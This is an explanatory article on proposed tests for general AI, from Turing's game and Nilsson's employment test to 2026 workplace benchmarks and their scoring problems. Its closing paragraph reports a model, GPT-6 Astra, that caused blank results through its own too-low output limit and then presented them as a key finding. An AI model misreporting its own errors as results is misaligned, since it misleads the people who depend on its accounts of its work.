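# Operational tests for general intelligence proposed by researchers and their current status

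## What a test of general intelligence has to specify

Operational tests for general intelligence are tasks that researchers have proposed as markers for the arrival of general AI, a system that can do the broad range of intellectual work that people can do. General AI is also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI. An operational test replaces the question of whether a system is intelligent with something it must observably do. Proposals since 2005 include doing people's jobs (from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson), earning a university degree (from the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel), making coffee in a stranger's kitchen (after a remark by Steve Wozniak of Apple) and turning $100,000 into $1 million (from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind).

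Researchers turned to such tests because they could not agree on what general intelligence is. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) acknowledged that the field had no consensus definition but thought its members could still agree on a practical goal. Without a definition, two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is general AI, but they can check whether it completes a given task.

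### The Turing test

The pattern goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing thought that settling "Can machines think?" by the ordinary meaning of the words would reduce it to an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to tell which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

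In Turing's test, typed answers hide the players' bodies and voices, and questions can cover almost any subject. His own examples ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. He also considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so lose the game. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. On that reading, passing is evidence that a machine thinks, but failing is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

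Large language models now pass the usual modern version of the Turing test, in which an interrogator chats with a person and a machine simultaneously and must pick the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with students and paid online participants. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang. In a repeat with fifteen-minute games, they picked the newer GPT-5 in 59%. The result has since held up in Finnish, where the researchers expected the model to fail. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested GPT-5.2 in games of 30 to 100 minutes, with a role description that the model had written for itself. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine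 and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the study could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine.

Few researchers have concluded from this that general AI is here. One reason is that interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and probed knowledge or reasoning, the kind of question Turing had in mind, in only 12%. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something, because people now expect the machine to know more than they do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen interprets the test as increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

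A second reason is that a pass depends on how good the judge is. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by an AI model, and gave the models the same task. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, people judging GPT-5's answers scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two kinds of answer with about 92% accuracy, so there were detectable differences that people mostly missed. The study used short written answers rather than live conversations, so the figures do not carry over directly to the chat experiments, but they show how a machine can fool human judges without matching human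 output.

### Five things to fix

People have argued for decades over how to run Turing's test, because his paper described a thought experiment and left much of the procedure open. His criterion for passing is a comparison with the man-and-woman game. Popular accounts often take the pass mark instead from his remark about five minutes of questioning and a 70% chance of a correct identification, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those numbers belong to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

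A test is resolvable if informed people who disagree about AI would agree on whether a system has passed it. To be resolvable, a test has to specify five things. The table lists them and compares Turing's description with the experiments of 2026.

| What the test must fix | Turing | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| The system tested | Any digital computer, suitably programmed | Named models, such as GPT-4.5, with a given prompt |
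| The task and setting | Typed questions on almost any subject; no length in the criterion | Text chat with two witnesses at once, for 5 or 15 minutes |
| The human help allowed | Any programming beforehand | A persona written by the researchers; no help during play |
| The pass mark and its judge | Interrogator errs as often as in the man-and-woman game; no word on who should judge | Interrogators do no better than chance; students and online participants judge |
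| The number of tries and the deadline | "A number of interrogators"; no deadline | 1,023 short games and 396 long ones; hypotheses registered in advance |

Each of these choices can change whether a system passes. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it, so it would have failed under a rule against researcher-written personas. The choice of judges also mattered, since Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 45% of its five-minute games against students and 65% against online participants. The number of tries matters most for tests with a large element of luck, because someone who may run a hundred attempts and report only the best can pass almost any such test.

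Adams and colleagues also argued that if the system, task and environment are vague, a team may stage a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat or compare with their own work. Small changes of setting can also turn one test into another. They cite the driverless car races that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored first across a desert and later through city streets. Much of the desert technology was useful in the city, but teams still had to rethink the task.

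### What chess got right and wrong

A test can meet every item on the checklist and still be a poor indicator of general AI. Tests differ in whether they are resolvable, in their validity (the degree to which a pass would show general ability rather than a narrow skill, a trick or luck), and in whether they give a partial score that shows how close a system is to passing.

Chess is the standard example of a test that is well specified but not a valid measure of general intelligence. Its rules determine who wins, tournament practice sets the conditions, and ratings measure the strength of players below the champion. Early AI researchers also thought it was valid. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. The next year Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever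 built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Luke Muehlhauser quotes the passage in *What is AGI?*, published in 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which he then ran. He adds that as late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected that a program of grandmaster strength would mean machine "ultra-intelligence" was very close.

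IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Adams and colleagues note that it could not readily apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. Newell and his co-authors had allowed for this possibility. They wrote that there might be a trick, one that was to human thinking as the wheel is to the leg, which would play excellent chess but teach people little about the mind, though they saw no such trick in sight. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, later explained that part of the trick is to exploit the limited number of continuations a player needs to consider.

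A machine may acquire a skill by a different route than people do, so a skill that suggests general ability in a person may not suggest it in a machine. Early researchers made an understandable mistake in inferring general ability from strong chess, because in people it goes with patience, memory and planning that are useful elsewhere. MIRI's post gives driverless cars as a second example. An AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a car that drove itself through traffic as proof of general AI, but Google built one partly by mapping almost every road in great detail beforehand.

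Researchers can't use a pass-or-fail test that no system can yet pass to tell which of two failing systems is closer, or what to fix. The Turing test produces a percentage, but it is a poor measure of progress toward general AI. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, and GPT-4o without a persona won 21%. These similar scores don't mean that the two were about equally close to general AI. Some participants judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

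A graded series of challenges does better, if each step is only slightly beyond current systems and a failure shows what went wrong. RoboCup, the robot soccer competition, is an example. Its long-term goal is to beat the human world champions, and its organisers have made the rules harder from year to year. Teams could enter clumsy robots from the start, and everyone could see the play improve. But this progress is limited to soccer, and Adams and colleagues judged the task too narrow to serve as a benchmark for general AI. A valid test has to put breadth before skill at any one task, because a program that plays any unfamiliar game badly is better evidence of generality than one that plays a single game superbly.

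### Many narrow programs in one box

A long list of tasks makes a test less narrow but allows a different kind of cheating, which Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement", after the programming construct that picks one of several branches depending on the input. A developer writes a separate program for every task on the list, then adds a simple controller that recognises the task and calls the right program. The combined system passes every task on the list but may fail at any other. MIRI's post describes a similar "Kludge AI", assembled from the best narrow programs of the day, which would be superhuman at a few things and terrible at most. Muehlhauser concedes that this is also a fair description of many people. He thinks the Kludge AI would lack the ability to handle more or less arbitrary new problems and to carry learning from one field into another.

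Adams and colleagues first reply that their approach does not encourage building a big switch, though they decline to rule out that human intelligence is itself something like one. This reply expresses a research preference and would not stop a determined developer. Their second reply is stronger. Many of the abilities on their list concern learning and generalisation, so the programs inside the switch would themselves have to be capable of a great deal of learning, which would make the whole system much closer to general AI than a bundle of fixed routines.

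That reply is weaker if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can then prepare a routine even for a "learning" task. The roadmap's own proposals are meant to prevent this. In its video-game scenario, the system must learn games that its developers did not know about before the competition. More generally, the roadmap recommends a few dozen related, fairly broad tasks in a setting drawn from a wide class, such as any preschool rather than one chosen beforehand.

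This makes it harder to settle whether a system has passed. The paper says that such a challenge is "not nearly as well specified as a chess contest", and defends the looseness as a reflection of how varied human intelligence is. It suggests that a system that did well on tasks covering half of the competency areas, in several scenarios, could fairly claim very substantial progress, and that one that covered 90% could claim to be almost there. It does not offer these figures as a rigorous measure of the distance left, and it is hard to see how they could be one, since the last tenth may be harder than the first.

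### A ranking to check against events

Muehlhauser's post for MIRI also lists four tests in what he called "(apparent) increasing order of difficulty": the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot college student test and Nilsson's employment test. Later evidence can contradict this order, which he hedged with "probably" at more than one step. He leaned toward the employment test as a working definition. The list does not include Suleyman's money test.

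As a forecast, the ranking implies that machines should pass the tests in that order. The first place looks right so far, although the passes of 2026 were in text alone. Muehlhauser had in mind the version for the $100,000 Loebner Prize, which he expected to require fooling half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation while also interpreting sound and images. Putting Nilsson's test last has some logical support, because Adams and colleagues treat making coffee in an unfamiliar house as a special case of it, and a test that covers many jobs can hardly be easier than one of the tasks it includes. No such argument shows that the coffee test is easier than the college degree, so that part of the ranking is a guess.

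## Nilsson's employment test and how it could be scored

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test in his 2005 *AI Magazine* article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" for pay. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, reproduces the central passage on its website.

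A machine could pass Nilsson's test without seeming human. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that both his test and the Turing test avoid defining intelligence by comparing machines with people. But Nilsson cared about useful work, not fooling anyone. The invented personality that won GPT-4.5 most of its Turing test games would not help it examine a bank's accounts.

To show which jobs he had in mind, Nilsson listed a sample of 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a US job-listing service, ranging from geographer and paralegal to dishwasher and roofer's helper. He used the same 22 titles in his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, and put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs.

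Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, because nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". Humans do them all as a group, but no single person does. Some of the jobs are open to almost any adult and others take years of training, so a machine that could do all 22 would have a wider range than anyone alive. An ordinary person could, however, learn a good many of them.

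### One machine or many

In the article's abstract, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued for building general-purpose, "educable" systems rather than automating work with special-purpose ones. These systems could learn, and people could teach them, to do any of thousands of jobs. They would start with limited built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had the same limitation as Deep Blue. Adams and colleagues say that adapting its technology for insurance or call-centre work is like performing brain surgery on a worker every time a new kind of task comes up. One of their requirements for general AI is that it can take on new tasks without being reprogrammed.

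Nilsson's measure of progress does not enforce this preference, because it counts the jobs that "machines" can do, whether or not one machine can do them all. If 22 companies each built a machine for a different one of the 22 jobs in the sample, the machines would together cover the whole list, but each would cover only about 5% of it. This is the "big switch" problem again, and the remedy is to score a single named system and limit how much its engineers may change between jobs. Without these rules, a perfect score would show that people had automated the economy, but not that any one system was general.

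### Jobs that machines do and jobs they could do

Nilsson also changed what his test measured partway through the article. He began with machines performing jobs, but later proposed testing "whether or not we have the capability to automate them", as quoted in Muehlhauser's post for MIRI. One reason was that many jobs would probably disappear, as making buggy whips had, so nobody would need to build machines to do them.

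The change moves the test from adoption (what employers use AI for) to capability (what AI could do if they used it). Because adoption is easier to observe, *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, defines human-level performance on a task as the level at which employers would stop paying people to do it. The essay also lists the drawbacks of counting displaced workers. Employers may be slow to adapt or unwilling to trust an unfamiliar system, the law may require a licensed person, and for many tasks nobody collects the employment figures. The count can also overstate what AI can do, because employers might accept somewhat worse work if it is much cheaper.

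Capability is therefore the better measure, but it is harder to establish. The number of employed paralegals is easy to look up, but to find out whether a system could do a paralegal's job, someone has to give it the work and judge the result. People who disagree about AI may also disagree about whether the trial was fair.

### What the test leaves open

The table applies the five-part checklist to Nilsson's proposal.

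| What the test must fix | What Nilsson proposed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The system tested | "AI programs" or "machines", preferably educable | Whether different machines may do different jobs |
| The task and setting | Jobs that people ordinarily do, with 22 examples | The full list, its date and its country |
| The human help allowed | Teaching | How much teaching, and whether engineers may adapt the system to each job |
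| The pass mark and its judge | Acceptable performance | What is acceptable, how many jobs are enough and who decides |
| The number of tries and the deadline | None in the definition | How long each trial lasts and how many failures the rules forgive |

"Acceptably" is the hardest of these to define. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) gives a usable rule in its instructions for estimating how much of a job AI could do. Work meets an acceptable professional standard if a supervisor, client or regulator would find it satisfactory, even if it is not perfect. A person may check it briefly, as a supervisor would check anyone's work. If someone has to revise it substantially, the AI has not completed the task. The rule also deals with much of the human-help problem, though a test's organisers would still have to choose the supervisor.

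*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 AI researchers, used a stricter standard than Nilsson's. It asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A dishwashing robot that cost $500 an hour could meet Nilsson's standard but not the survey's, because human dishwashers cost less.

The survey also has an explicit pass mark, which is every task, whereas Nilsson's wording varies. His abstract mentions "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay", his definition refers to "the jobs", and the passage Muehlhauser quotes is limited to "economically important jobs". A system that could do 60% of jobs would pass on the first wording, if jobs stand in for tasks, and fail on a strict reading of the second. On the third, the result would depend on which jobs were considered important.

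### A formula for the score

Nilsson's fraction becomes a number once the organisers have made these choices. Number the jobs on the list and call any one of them j. Let a_j be 1 if the system can do job j acceptably and 0 if it can't, and let w_j be the weight of that job. The score is

S = Σ w_j a_j / Σ w_j

where Σ means adding up over all the jobs. S runs from 0, for a system that can do none of them, to 1, for a system that can do them all. Giving every job the same weight produces the plain fraction of jobs that Nilsson described. Giving each job a weight equal to the number of people who do it produces the fraction of workers whose jobs the system could do.

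Scoring each job as 1 or 0 has a precedent. In their 2017 study of automation, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) re-examines, Frey and Osborne began by hand-coding 70 occupations as either fully automatable or not. The drawback is that a system gets no credit for doing most of a job. If it could do 80% of the work in every occupation but all of the work in none, S would be 0.

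The alternative is to let a_j be a fraction. The 2025 instructions do this within each task, by splitting it into subtasks and taking the share of working time that AI could cover alone. The 80% system would then score 0.8. This measures progress better, but employers could not hand over a single job to such a system, so calling its score four-fifths of a pass would be misleading. Some studies turn the fraction back into a yes or no by counting an occupation as replaceable once enough of its tasks are replaceable. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the cut-off in such studies "somewhat arbitrary". A scorer could avoid the cut-off by publishing both the share of work and the share of whole jobs.

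### A worked example

The choice of weights can change the result severalfold, as Nilsson's sample shows. The table sorts the 22 jobs by what they mainly require.

| Kind of work | Jobs in Nilsson's sample | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Screen-only | Financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, proofreader, geographer | 5 |
| In person | Meeting and convention planner, receptionist, library assistant, procurement and sales engineer, lodging manager, tour guide and escort, security guard, retail salesperson, marriage and family counselor | 9 |
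| Manual | Maid and housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm, greenhouse and nursery worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, engine and other machine assembler, hand packer and packager | 8 |

A hypothetical system that could do every screen-only job and none of the others would score 5/22, or 23%, with equal weights.

The sorting is a matter of judgement, since some geographers do fieldwork and some counselors see clients by video. If the planner, the sales engineer and the counselor also count as screen-only, the same calculation gives 8/22, or 36%.

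The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of US employees in each occupation in May 2025, which can be used as employment weights. Nine of Nilsson's jobs are enough to show the effect of weighting, because they include the two largest US occupations.

| Occupation | US employees, May 2025 | Screen-only |
|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 million | No |
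| Retail salespersons | 3.9 million | No |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 392,880 | Yes |
| Meeting, convention and event planners | 142,860 | No |
| Computer programmers | 92,230 | Yes |
| Financial examiners | 67,830 | Yes |
| Marriage and family therapists | 66,740 | No |
| Lodging managers | 42,620 | No |
| Geographers | 1,400 | Yes |

The four screen-only occupations have 554,340 of the roughly 9.0 million employees in these nine jobs. The hypothetical system therefore scores 6% on the nine jobs when they are weighted by employment, compared with 44% (4/9) when each job counts equally. Proofreading is the only screen-only job among the other thirteen. Adding those thirteen would raise the employment-weighted score above 6% only if proofreaders made up more than 6% of their combined workforce, which is very unlikely in a group that includes security guards, cleaners, receptionists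 and packers. Across the whole sample, the system scores 23% with equal weights and probably less than 6% with employment weights.

Weighting each job by its total pay gives a figure in between. The Bureau reports that average annual pay in the largest low-wage occupations, including home health aides and retail salespersons, ranges from $32,150 to $46,590. Based on that range for those two jobs and the published averages for the other seven, the system's share of the nine jobs' total pay is between 10% and 14%.

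How job titles are interpreted affects the score as much as the weights do. The Bureau lists 92,230 computer programmers and, as a separate occupation, 1,687,890 software developers. Many people would call both groups programmers. Counting the developers under Nilsson's "Computer Programmer" raises the same system's employment-weighted score on the nine jobs from 6% to 21%.

Weighting jobs by current employment also brings back the buggy-whip problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* survey for May 2024 counted 109,870 programmers, 16% fewer than a year earlier. The statistics don't show why. But if employers replaced every worker in the four screen-only occupations with the hypothetical system, those jobs would have no weight, and the system's score would fall from 6% to zero because it had succeeded.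 A scorer can prevent this by keeping the job list and weights from a base year.

The Bureau's survey excludes the self-employed, household workers, unpaid family members and most of farming, so it undercounts at least two of the jobs in the sample: farm workers and the aides whom families hire directly. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* objects more broadly that Nilsson looked only at conspicuous, paid jobs and ignored unpaid and unnoticed work. Some of that unnoticed work happens within ordinary jobs. A receptionist, for example, may calm an angry visitor or notice that a colleague is ill, even if neither duty is in the job description. People also do unnoticed work to keep AI systems running, and a scorer who missed it would credit the machine with their work.

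Equal weights are closer to what Nilsson wanted to know, because general ability depends on how many kinds of work a system can do, not on how many people do each kind. However, an equally weighted score depends on how finely the list divides the work. America's Job Bank had more than 1,500 titles, while the Bureau uses about 830 occupations and O*NET, a US database of job descriptions, has 923. Employment weights depend much less on how an occupation is split, since the parts still add up to the same number of workers, but they reflect economic effects more than generality. Publishing both scores would be sensible.

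The weights of tasks within each job may matter much less. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* repeated an earlier analysis by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had rated how suitable 18,939 job tasks were for machine learning and averaged the ratings for each occupation. Weighting the tasks by importance gave almost the same results as counting them equally, with a correlation of 0.986. The study rated suitability and did not test any system on the work, but it suggests that a scorer should focus first on the list of jobs.

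Seventeen of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's test need a body or a human presence, so a system could do all screen-only work and still be far from passing. Some people would call that system general AI because it can do intellectual work, while others would also require physical work. No weighting of the jobs can settle that disagreement.

### A vocational exam for every job

In his post for MIRI, Muehlhauser suggested making the employment test more definite by drawing up an official list of economically important jobs, producing a vocational exam for each, and measuring machines' performance on the exams. His example was the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence.

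Exams would replace "acceptably" with a published pass mark and an examiner, and each result would give one value of a_j. Testers would still have to choose the jobs and weights. They would also have to write many new exams, since jobs such as dishwasher and hand packer don't normally require one.

Muehlhauser called his own proposal a bit "unfair" because he doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. He defended it by arguing that many unusually skilled people could perhaps pass nearly all of the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each skill. A general AI with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep should be able to train itself much more quickly. On this view, failing shows little if the system had no chance to study, so the rules would have to specify a training period.

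A more serious difficulty is that exams are designed for people. Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that vocational tests can give misleading results for AI because they are meant to distinguish between people or judge whether a person is fit for a role. As with chess, a machine could do well without having the other abilities we would expect of a person who did well. A person who can reverse a truck neatly into a bay can also recognise a child on the road in a Halloween costume, so the driving exam doesn't need to test this, but a machine that can park the truck might not recognise the child.

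*Beyond the Turing Test* rejects job interviews for AI on the same grounds. The essay says GPT-4 outscored 90% of candidates on the bar exam but still made up facts. It recommends trial projects instead, which would take a skilled person hours, days or longer and depend on the kind of background an employee picks up over time. The AI should be compared with people who normally do that job, who are usually better at it than the average person. The essay offers no self-contained project for jobs that consist largely of dealing with colleagues and customers.

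### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In January 2026, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which covers some of those jobs (*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026). The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work to do on that computer. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

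Ng wanted a check on companies that say general AI is close after quietly adopting a less demanding definition of it. He also objected to benchmarks with fixed questions because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. In his test, the judge can choose any work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. This also guards against the "big switch", a system that selects among separate programs built for known jobs.

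The test is also closer than vocational exams to what Nilsson asked for in 2005. The AI has to learn the job during the trial, from the training and feedback a new employee would get, so the trial measures whether it is educable. A skilled professional provides the standard, which defines "acceptably" even for jobs that have no exam.

Ng still leaves out several items on the checklist. He doesn't specify who the judges are, how many there should be or whether they know which subject is the AI. He doesn't set the number of jobs or say what happens if the AI matches one professional and falls short of another. The setting also excludes anything that requires a body. A system could pass Ng's test and get 23% on Nilsson's sample, or a little more if counselling and event planning can be done over Zoom. This exclusion fits Ng's definition of general AI, which is based on intellectual work, but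 it makes his test a part of Nilsson's rather than a replacement for it.

Nobody had run the test when Ng published it. He wrote about a possible competition and said it would be good if every AI system fell short, because that would reduce hype and the risk of an investment bubble.

Anyone who runs the test will have to decide how many jobs to include. Suppose the organisers draw jobs at random from a fixed list of computer-based work, and the AI passes every trial. If it can do a share p of the jobs on the list, its chance of passing n trials in a row is pⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single pass rules out only values of p below 5%, so one judge's few days of call-centre work would be almost no evidence of generality. Twenty-two passes in a row, the size of Nilsson's sample, would rule out values below 87%. Showing that the AI can do at least 95% of the jobs would take 59 passes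 in a row.

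## How much paid work AI can do in 2026

The closest measurements to Nilsson's fraction come from benchmarks that test AI on parts of jobs, such as a report or a freelance project, and their results differ widely. In February 2026 the best AI model matched or beat professionals in 74% of comparisons on GDPval, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. By November the best Remote Labor Index score had risen to 41.3%.

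### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI built GDPval to find out what AI can do at work without waiting for employers to adopt it, which may take years. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

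Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one. In one example, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to look up the standards that apply and then prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices.

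For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in 2025, when graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

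*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the best score had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%. Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%, because each would win 43% of the comparisons and the ties would count for both. So the model was already ahead of the professionals it was compared with on these tasks.

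This doesn't mean that it could do 74% of the 44 jobs, or even one of them. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work, communication between people, proprietary software and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge. They also put everything the model needed to know in the request, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. Performance fell when the researchers supplied less context.

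The pass mark also differs from Nilsson's "acceptably", because the model's work is compared with a professional's. A model can lose with work that a client would have accepted, or win because the professional's version was poor. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Brand and Burnham say that about 5% of the tasks have become easier over time. One example is a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now look up.

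### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 complete projects that clients might buy from a freelancer. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected them, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. One project is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, and another is to write a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The projects took professionals 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

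The main score is the automation rate, the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. Their agreement rate was 94.4%, much higher than on GDPval, although agreement is easier when the AI fails nearly every project.

In October 2025, AI agents failed at nearly every project. Manus had the best automation rate at 2.5%, or about six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so its score weighted by price was only 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the work from all the agents tested, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was a video that ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

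In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 raised the best score to 15.8%, roughly double the 8.3% of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). A score of 41.3% corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects, up from six a year earlier.

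Some of this increase came from giving the models more resources. Brand and Burnham say that the first evaluations had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a budget of $30 per project. For the July round, the testers allowed up to 24 hours and installed more than 30 professional applications. They raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. They also added a second AI agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision.

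None of this counts as human help. If the checklist defines the tested system as the model plus its software and budget, the new set-up is a better system, and an employer could buy it. But the 2025 and 2026 scores don't isolate how much the models themselves improved.

### Can AI judge the work?

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI judge that opens the files in the appropriate applications and assesses whether a client would accept them. The researchers calibrated the judge on earlier models, which had a combined human-judged score of 3.3%, and then applied it to two new ones. It scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the same order as the human evaluators did.

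One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can make a mistake. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and agents are still weak at using 3D software.

So for now, someone outside the system has to decide what is acceptable in Nilsson's test. An AI judge's scores may be good enough to show which of two models is better, but its estimate of how much work either can do could be off by a factor of two or three.

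### Why the scores were so far apart

The gap between 74% and 4% in February 2026 doesn't seem to come from GDPval giving the model more context. Brand and Burnham point out that both benchmarks supply all the necessary information, and that neither lets the AI ask a client questions. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed client interaction or teamwork.

The kind of work explains more of the difference. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, and usually produce a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of design, video, audio and 3D work, partly because its evaluators need to see or hear the result. AI models have been weaker at this than at text. The work was also harder because the agents used a Linux desktop, which doesn't run programs such as Photoshop.

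Paid work also has to be complete and consistent. A client who orders a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds needs all six, and they have to show the same earbuds. Evaluators found inconsistencies between files in 15% of the AI work in 2025, including a house whose appearance changed from one view to another. A client can't use a product video in which the product changes shape, whereas a spreadsheet with a few weaknesses can still be better than a colleague's.

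How long a project takes a person seems to affect AI performance less than one would expect. Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that, within the index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

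A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, tests whether AI can handle a messier workplace. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and each takes experts about two hours. The agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files, abandoned drafts and documents about other clients. The top score in February was 30%, far below GDPval's, even though most of the answers are short texts. One reason is probably the disorganized files, and another is that the developers had used AI models to help make the tasks harder.

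By autumn, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed a top score of 75.5%, for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. Mercor had released version 1.1 of the benchmark by then, so this score may not be strictly comparable with the earlier one. An AI model also marks the answers, though it checks them against a list of specific facts, which is easier than judging a design.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Earlier best score | Latest best score |
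|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations, about 7 hours each for a person | 47.6% (2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, about 29 hours each | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law tasks, about 2 hours each | 30% (February 2026) | 75.5% (autumn 2026) |

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

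In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The remaining 35% may also be the hardest. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks, which its own mistake had caused, as a key finding about the models.

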